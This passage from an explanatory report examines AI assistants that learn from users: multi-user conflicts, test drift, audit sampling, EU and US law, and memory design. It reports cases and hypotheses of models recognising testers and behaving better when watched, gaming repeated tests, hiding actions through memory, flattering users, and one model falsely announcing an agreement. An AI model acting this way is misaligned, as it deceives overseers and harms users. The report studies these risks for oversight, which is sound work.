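w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w<sub>N</sub>U<sub>N</sub>

where U is how well the action serves each of the N users and w is how much that user's interests count. The action must also obey fixed rules, for instance about who may see what.

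The formula does not say what the weights should be, and they can decide the outcome. In the shared thread, siding with Ana gives her 0.9 and Beth 0.1, while urging repair gives each 0.6. If Beth's weight is 1 and Ana's is w, siding with Ana wins when

0.9w + 0.1 > 0.6w + 0.6

which means that w must be above 1.67. If the company gave Ana twice Beth's weight because she is more senior, the assistant would stop mediating and take her side.

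Current language models are not trained to handle relations among users. The usual training format has one user role, so software has to merge messages from several people into that role and label them with names. Training on ratings also normally reduces everyone's preferences to a single score.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with simulated coworkers. In one task, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help to continue it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly carried out 86% of requests when they were compatible and 62% when they conflicted. Newer models did better. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2% to 91.2% for the open model GLM-5.3.

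Arranging a meeting was harder, even though no participant outranked another. GLM-5.3 had the best result but failed in about a fifth of cases. In one conversation, a weaker model, Llama-3-70B, announced an agreement although a participant had said that the time did not suit them. Such an error could easily start an argument between colleagues who each think the other agreed.

The correct answers in the conflict task favour the more senior person, so a high score partly means that a model obeys the hierarchy. The researchers stress that this is a feature of the test and "not a recommendation". They think authority should come from explicit rules about who owns or has delegated a piece of work, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. Otherwise the assistant could strengthen people who already have more power.

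The companies' published rules deal more with access than with disagreements. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* says that when several people direct the assistant, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply. Claude therefore has its own accounts in each channel, and an administrator decides what they can reach. A member who can't open a code repository may be able to ask Claude to read it. *Claude Tag*, a page on a personal website, reports that since September 2026 members have also been able to connect their own tools for requests they make in a channel.

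These rules determine what Claude can access, not whose instructions it should follow. According to Anthropic's documentation, a standing instruction from one member applies to everyone's threads in the channel. Anyone there can also correct the channel's notes, so the last person to edit them could prevail in a disagreement over how to do something.

Limits on who may use the assistant can also distort its view of a dispute. According to Anthropic, if an administrator has restricted Beth's access and she replies in a thread that Ana started, Claude can tell that a message arrived but cannot read it. Claude's summary of their disagreement would then rely on Ana's account. This matters more if Claude joins in without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that Claude decides whether to do so based partly on the channel's conversations and its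 memory.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach to memory with group chats, in which up to about twenty people could talk to ChatGPT together. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or save new memories from them. ChatGPT therefore could not draw on what one member had told it in private, and everyone read the same replies. OpenAI suggested using it as an "impartial referee" in friendly debates. The company has since begun to retire the feature, and users have been unable to create or join group chats since 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

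Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rejects the idea that helpfulness means pleasing the user and says that Claude should give appropriate weight to different stakeholders. These are good reasons not to flatter Ana at Beth's expense, but a team needs more specific guidance. On questions about work, the assistant could follow whoever is responsible for that work and tell the others that it has done so. In personal disputes, it should not take instructions from either side about the other, whatever their rank.

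An employer that pays for an assistant can reasonably expect it to serve the company in decisions about budgets or deadlines. But if employees suspect that it also uses what they say in confidence for the company's benefit, they will stop telling it things, and it will be less useful to everyone.

### A model that helped groups agree

A model can also bring people closer together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps a small group write a joint statement on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

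Each member of the group first writes an opinion. A language model uses these opinions to draft several statements for the group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise that draft, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. Results were similar in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

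The Habermas Machine also optimises for approval, but everyone has to approve of the same text, so it lacks a private adviser's incentive to side with Ana and Beth separately. A statement that pleases half the group and offends the rest does badly, just as siding with Ana did in the shared thread.

The comparison with human mediators was not very demanding, because they were participants rather than professionals. The system also did not check whether the opinions rested on true claims, so people could agree on something false. Strangers who discuss the voting age have much less at stake than colleagues who feel betrayed. Participants wrote their opinions for the system to use, so the study did not test how it would handle information shared in confidence.

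## Testing and regulating a model that changes with its users

Companies usually test a model before they release it, and much of the regulation of AI relies on such tests. The results may not describe how the model behaves with a particular user, because the model may have changed since the test or may treat that user differently from the people or programs that tested it. The standard benchmarks in the manipulation experiments failed because the models behaved differently with some users than they did in the tests.

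### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains the first problem through its imaginary coding assistant, whose weights change as people use it. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Its behaviour can then change without anyone attacking it. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so training on their satisfaction teaches the assistant to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more carefully than other users' questions.

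Small changes can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose the tested version refuses 98% of harmful requests and each update lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points. A developer who compares each version only with the one before would see nothing alarming. After 30 updates, the model would refuse 95%, so it would comply with five harmful requests in 100 instead of two. At the pace of Cursor's updates, this would take about six days. Developers therefore need to compare new versions with the one that passed the original test.

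The Oxford group's example is a thought experiment, and the large chatbot companies still release separate versions of their models and can test each one. The group treats stored memory as a lesser problem because it is easier to correct. But changes in memory can make test results out of date, as when ordinary conversations loosened the rules in OpenClaw's files.

The second problem, which Bogen describes, is that most tests examine a model by itself or with its tools, while the risks of personalisation come from combining the model with what it has stored about someone. Testing a chatbot with an empty memory shows how it behaves with a new user, but not how it behaves with two years of notes about Ana.

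Deciding which models some laws cover would also be difficult. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the European Union and California apply some rules only to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power. If models gain abilities while people use them, the computing power used in training becomes a worse guide to what they can do. There could also be at least as many different models as users.

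### Whether a model's values could drift

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning during use could change a model's goals as well as its abilities. Developers choose their training material carefully, but a model that learns while it works learns from whatever that work rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

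A model's values could also change when it reasons about its own goals. It might find that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, decide that one always comes first and save that conclusion. The conclusion would disappear at the end of the chat if the model had no memory, but once saved it can affect every later session and, if memory is shared, spread to other copies of the model. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, makes a similar point about beliefs. An agent that can remember where to file reports can also remember how to hide its actions.

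These are predictions, and the examples from deployed products are weak. The loosened rules in OpenClaw's files are the closest experimental evidence, but those rules concerned permissions rather than deeper goals. Herd thinks researchers can study how learning affects an agent's aims without waiting for more capable agents.

The LessWrong post also argues that the danger is much smaller if updates are readable and limited in how far they can move the model from the version that passed its tests. When an agent learns only by writing notes, a person or another program can check the notes for a changed goal, delete it and return the agent to its tested state. Limiting the size of the memory also helps, because testers can fill it and see what happens. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary behavioural tests would be good enough for such systems. It says companies are somewhat unlikely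 to release models with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, although competition from open models might push them to.

This reply is convincing when applied to most current chatbots, whose memories are text. But reading a note doesn't always reveal how it will affect the model. The summaries of hostile discussions passed a toxicity filter, and the notes about favourite colours in the manipulation experiments looked harmless. Readable notes therefore make testing feasible only if someone also checks how the model responds to them.

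### How many conversations an auditor would have to read

An obvious way to find out how a chatbot treats its users is to read a random sample of their conversations. This works badly when few users are affected. Suppose a chatbot treats 1 user in 10,000 badly in every conversation, and an auditor reads n conversations, each with a different user. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad case is

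1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>

| Conversations read | Chance of including a bad case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

An auditor who reads 10,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong can't rule out a problem that affects 1 in 10,000 users. Among 500 million users, that would be 50,000 people.

The auditor probably needs more than 30,000 conversations, because a model that exploits someone may not do so every time. If it exploits affected users in only one of every five conversations, the auditor needs about 150,000 for a 95% chance of finding a case. Frequent updates add to the workload. A company that releases a version every five hours would have to review about 144,000 conversations a day to read 30,000 from each version.

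The auditor also has to recognise bad cases. Someone who read the chat about the film festival pass without knowing that the booking tool had failed would think the model gave reasonable advice. If auditors miss half of the bad cases, they need to read twice as many conversations to find the same number.

A program can check more conversations than a person can, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose a program flags every bad conversation and 1% of harmless ones. In a sample of 30,000 conversations with about three bad ones, it would flag those three and about 300 harmless ones, and a person would have to tell them apart.

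Auditors could focus on the users they expect a model to mistreat. Suppose it mistreats 1 in 10,000 users, all of them among the 1% whose notes mention that they rely heavily on the chatbot. The rate in that group is then 1 in 100, so about 300 conversations give a 95% chance of finding at least one case, compared with about 30,000 when sampling from all users. But this approach would miss a model that mistreats people for a trait auditors didn't suspect, such as liking red.

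Privacy limits all of these methods. To understand why someone got a particular reply, an auditor may need the notes stored about them as well as the chat, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their friends. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise serious privacy concerns. A model can summarise the chats instead, as in Anthropic's study, but its summaries may miss the same faults that appear in its own replies.

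Companies can also cite privacy to deny outsiders access. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers studying personalised political misinformation in advertising, saying they had violated users' privacy. The researchers and regulators disputed this. Outsiders would find private chatbot conversations even harder to study.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets developers process sensitive data, such as details of health or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. It mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs as a particular concern. Developers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

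### Tests with invented users

Testers can create the conditions that might produce rare cases instead of searching real conversations for them. They write a long history for an invented person, let the chatbot build its memory from it, and then ask for advice. This puts nobody's privacy at risk, and the testers know which facts a good answer should take into account.

Testers learn the most when they ask the chatbot the same question under user profiles that differ in only one respect, such as how lonely the user seems. If the chatbot gave harmful advice in 5% of conversations with lonely users and 1% of conversations with others, testers would need about 280 conversations with each group for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference.

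Researchers have already obtained clear results this way, for example with the chef Mateo and with profiles in which they reversed a preference. Companies have published little about whether they run similar tests before releasing a model.

Testers can't try every kind of user, because just twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations. It makes sense to start with traits that would make someone easier to exploit, such as loneliness or debt, then add randomly chosen ones to check for unexpected effects.

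Invented histories are also simpler than real ones. According to the LessWrong post, it is possible to write a memory as large as a real user's, but much harder to imitate months in which each reply affected what the person did next. If a chatbot's advice led Ana to avoid her manager, and she later returned with a new problem at work, the notes from that later conversation would depend on the earlier advice. Simulated users can reproduce some of this, as in the 80-session experiment on disclosure, but how well they do so is limited by the model that plays them.

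Testers can find out whether memory causes a problem by comparing a chatbot with memory to the same chatbot without it. Without this comparison, the researchers in Google DeepMind's five-day trial might have concluded that memory made people feel closer to the chatbot. Testers can also control for the effect of a long context by using synthetic conversations unrelated to the user.

### Retesting and going back

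Developers would still need to repeat their pre-release tests as the model changes. The Oxford group suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, and re-evaluating it whenever it drifts too far. A developer could give every version the same 1,000 harmful requests and retest the model fully if it refuses fewer than 97% of them. The developer could not detect a single fall of 0.1 percentage points, as in the earlier example, because chance alone moves such a score by about half a point, but a fall from 98% to 95% would be very hard to miss.

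If a model learns from repeated tests, it might become good at passing them instead of becoming safe. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the questions out of the model's training data. The Oxford group also hopes researchers will be able to check whether the parts of a model that produce refusals survive each update. That could give warning before the model's behaviour changes, but the group acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

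When a test fails, the developer needs to be able to undo the change. Restoring the old weights, as OpenAI did after ChatGPT's flattering update, doesn't remove notes that the faulty version wrote, and the old version would read them in later chats. The developer therefore has to roll back memory too, which requires a record of which version wrote each note. Rolling back memory also loses good lessons, as the strictest check on OpenClaw's files did.

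The update logs that the Oxford group proposes would let a developer undo a particular change instead of everything since a certain date. They would also help establish who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of a tool gradually makes it discriminate against some clients. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The companies that built the tool understand the risk much better but no longer fully control what the tool learns.

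### What European law requires

Three parts of the AI Act are especially relevant to models that learn from users. One is already in force, and the others will have little effect before the end of 2027.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

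The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if a company didn't intend to manipulate users. But the law firm Freshfields reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban in some conditions. A developer whose model learned from users' ratings to exploit them could argue that this was incidental. The argument would be much weaker if tests had shown a consistent pattern of exploitation and the developer had released the model anyway.

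The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what earlier sections describe. A companion that keeps someone up an extra 15 minutes probably doesn't break this law, but one that encourages a dependent user to take drugs might. The law's list of vulnerabilities is also narrower than the idea of a gameable user. It's unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation, and liking red certainly doesn't, although the ban on manipulative techniques could still protect such a user.

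Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring tool prefers one kind of applicant and then learns from the people who were hired, it could become more biased with each round.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantially modified system counts as a new system and must be assessed again. Article 43 exempts changes due to continued learning if the provider determined them in advance, and Recital 128 adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

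July's amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 43 wasn't postponed, and its rule on learning systems hasn't changed. But the article sets out how compliance with the postponed requirements is checked, so it has little effect for now.

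Systems on the market before those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But a hiring tool released in November 2027 that keeps learning could behave very differently two years later without anyone having redesigned it, and its provider might argue that the rules still don't apply.

Ordinary chatbots are not high-risk by default under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by building a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot. It's less clear how the Act applies if personnel staff use their company's general assistant to compare candidates. An assistant with shared memory makes such uses more likely, since it already holds information about everyone involved.

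The European Commission's AI Office now supervises most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can demand access to these systems, order companies to keep data and appoint outside auditors. These powers could solve some of the access problems Bogen describes, if the Office has enough staff to use them. The Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after release.

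### The right to have data erased

The EU's GDPR also covers systems that are not high-risk, and its Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A company can erase Ana's notes or her adapter fairly easily. Notes about her in a shared memory are also her personal data, even if they came from a colleague's conversation.

Whether the right extends to shared weights depends on whether they contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or get such data from its replies, is insignificant. The tests for memorisation described earlier are therefore legally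 important, as is training with differential privacy.

A person can ask a company to erase their data if the company had no legal basis for training on it (Velli, 2024). The authorities can also impose fines or temporary limits, or order erasure themselves, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Opinion On Personal Data Processing Relating To AI Model Development*. But if the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not make later use of the model unlawful. A user may therefore prove that the company misused their data without getting the model changed.

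### American rules for companion chatbots

The most direct legal limits on chatbot memory come from US states and mainly protect children. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and from 2027 must report on it every year. Loring (2025), in *AI Regulatory Update*, notes that people injured by a violation can sue.

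A second California law, signed on 10 September 2026, directly regulates memory. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must turn off lasting memory for children by default, with some different provisions from the age of 16, and only a parent can turn it on. Operators that allow children must also assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They also need independent audits and annual risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Annual assessments are a step towards scheduled retesting, although a model could change many times between assessments.

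A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes further. It bans chatbots from using a child's health or personal details from an earlier session, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Governor Kathy Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep such information, but the rule as reported restricts only its use. The law also bans flattery and sycophancy towards children without defining either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), that vague categories like these could make the law harder to enforce.

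New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that courts can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data and any models trained on it. Companies must also apply the rules to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, so some adults will benefit.

These laws would not help Ana at work. California's new law exempts certain workplace chatbots and New York's exempts internal business tools, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026). Both states also give adults who have confirmed their age little protection against a chatbot that flatters them because it remembers what they like to hear.

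### Approving updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices have already had to deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with a device. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

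- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. It promises to release an update only if the updated program finds at least 92% of the tumours in a separate set of scans, with no loss of accuracy for women or older patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that meet these conditions without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as looking for heart disease as well, would normally need a new review.

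Article 43 of the AI Act is based on the same idea. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define their original assessment, and a broader one means fewer changes need reassessment. A plan simply to "improve the assistant from user feedback" would permit almost any change, including the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. A useful plan for an office assistant might let it learn company vocabulary and report formats but not let it change when it asks for permission. The plan would also set the results each update must achieve in tests with invented users.

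The analogy with medical devices has several weaknesses. Doctors can often confirm whether a scan shows a tumour, but there is no similar way to check whether advice about a marriage is right. General chatbots also have no single intended purpose, and Schnurr notes that they lack an initial assessment against which a regulator could compare later changes.

Unlike the lung program, which can't make its patients' scans easier to read, a chatbot can change the people whose reactions it learns from. Its scores may therefore improve because users have become more dependent on it. A plan for a chatbot would need measures that don't rely on users' approval, such as the accuracy of its answers or whether it still tells people unwelcome facts.

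Advance approval can fail even in medicine when systems depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to determine when to raise an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but it also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms become less reliable. An assistant that shares its memory with other agents could cause a similar problem.

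The FDA's approach is still the best available template for updates that affect many users. It requires a company to plan in advance what its product may learn and what result would stop a release. A company could adopt such a plan voluntarily, but the plan would be more credible if an outside body checked it.

### Choices for developers and users

Developers don't have to wait for regulators. They can limit what their systems learn, and each way of doing so has a price.

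| Choice | What it helps prevent | What it leaves | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning across users | Leakage and contamination through memory and training | Flattery and errors based on a person's own notes | The benefit of other people's corrections |
| Learning only from users who opt in | Use of data from people who never agreed | Exposure of others whom those users mention | Lessons from people who don't opt in |
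| Short retention | Old notes that reappear or get stolen | Whatever the weights have already learned | Continuity in long projects |
| Visible and editable memory | Wrong notes that nobody corrects | Hidden effects of correct notes | The time it takes to check |

Avoiding all learning across users is the safest choice for personal facts and preferences. It gives up little, since sharing preferences across users made assistants perform worse in ShareMem's tests. But it is too strict for general knowledge, such as a change to a tax form.

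Asking people to opt in is fairer than using a default they never notice. Opt-in matters most for training, because removing someone's data from the weights is difficult. But the people who opt in may differ from those who don't, so a model that learned only from enthusiastic users might become worse for cautious ones.

Deleting notes after 30 days would help Ana, because a note about her interview could not affect next spring's staffing plan. But it would also destroy evidence. If users complained in June that an assistant had been manipulating them since January, an auditor would find only the last month of notes. A company could keep a restricted log for longer, but the log would need the same protection as the notes.

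Showing users what a model remembers is useful only if the display is accurate. Bogen found that xAI's Grok had an instruction never to confirm to users that it had forgotten or changed a memory. The instruction avoids false promises, but it also means users cannot find out from the chatbot whether a deletion worked. A separate page that lists what the system has stored, and shows which notes it used for a reply, would be more reliable than asking the model. If memory is shared, the page should also show who can read each note.

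A sensible default for a workplace assistant would be to keep personal notes separate, share only work knowledge that somebody has approved, and train on conversations only with permission. Until assistants work this way, users can partly protect themselves. Ana could use a personal account instead of her employer's, turn off memory and training before discussing her interview, and avoid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in that chat. This takes less than a minute, but she has to realise beforehand that she wouldn't want the assistant to learn from the conversation.
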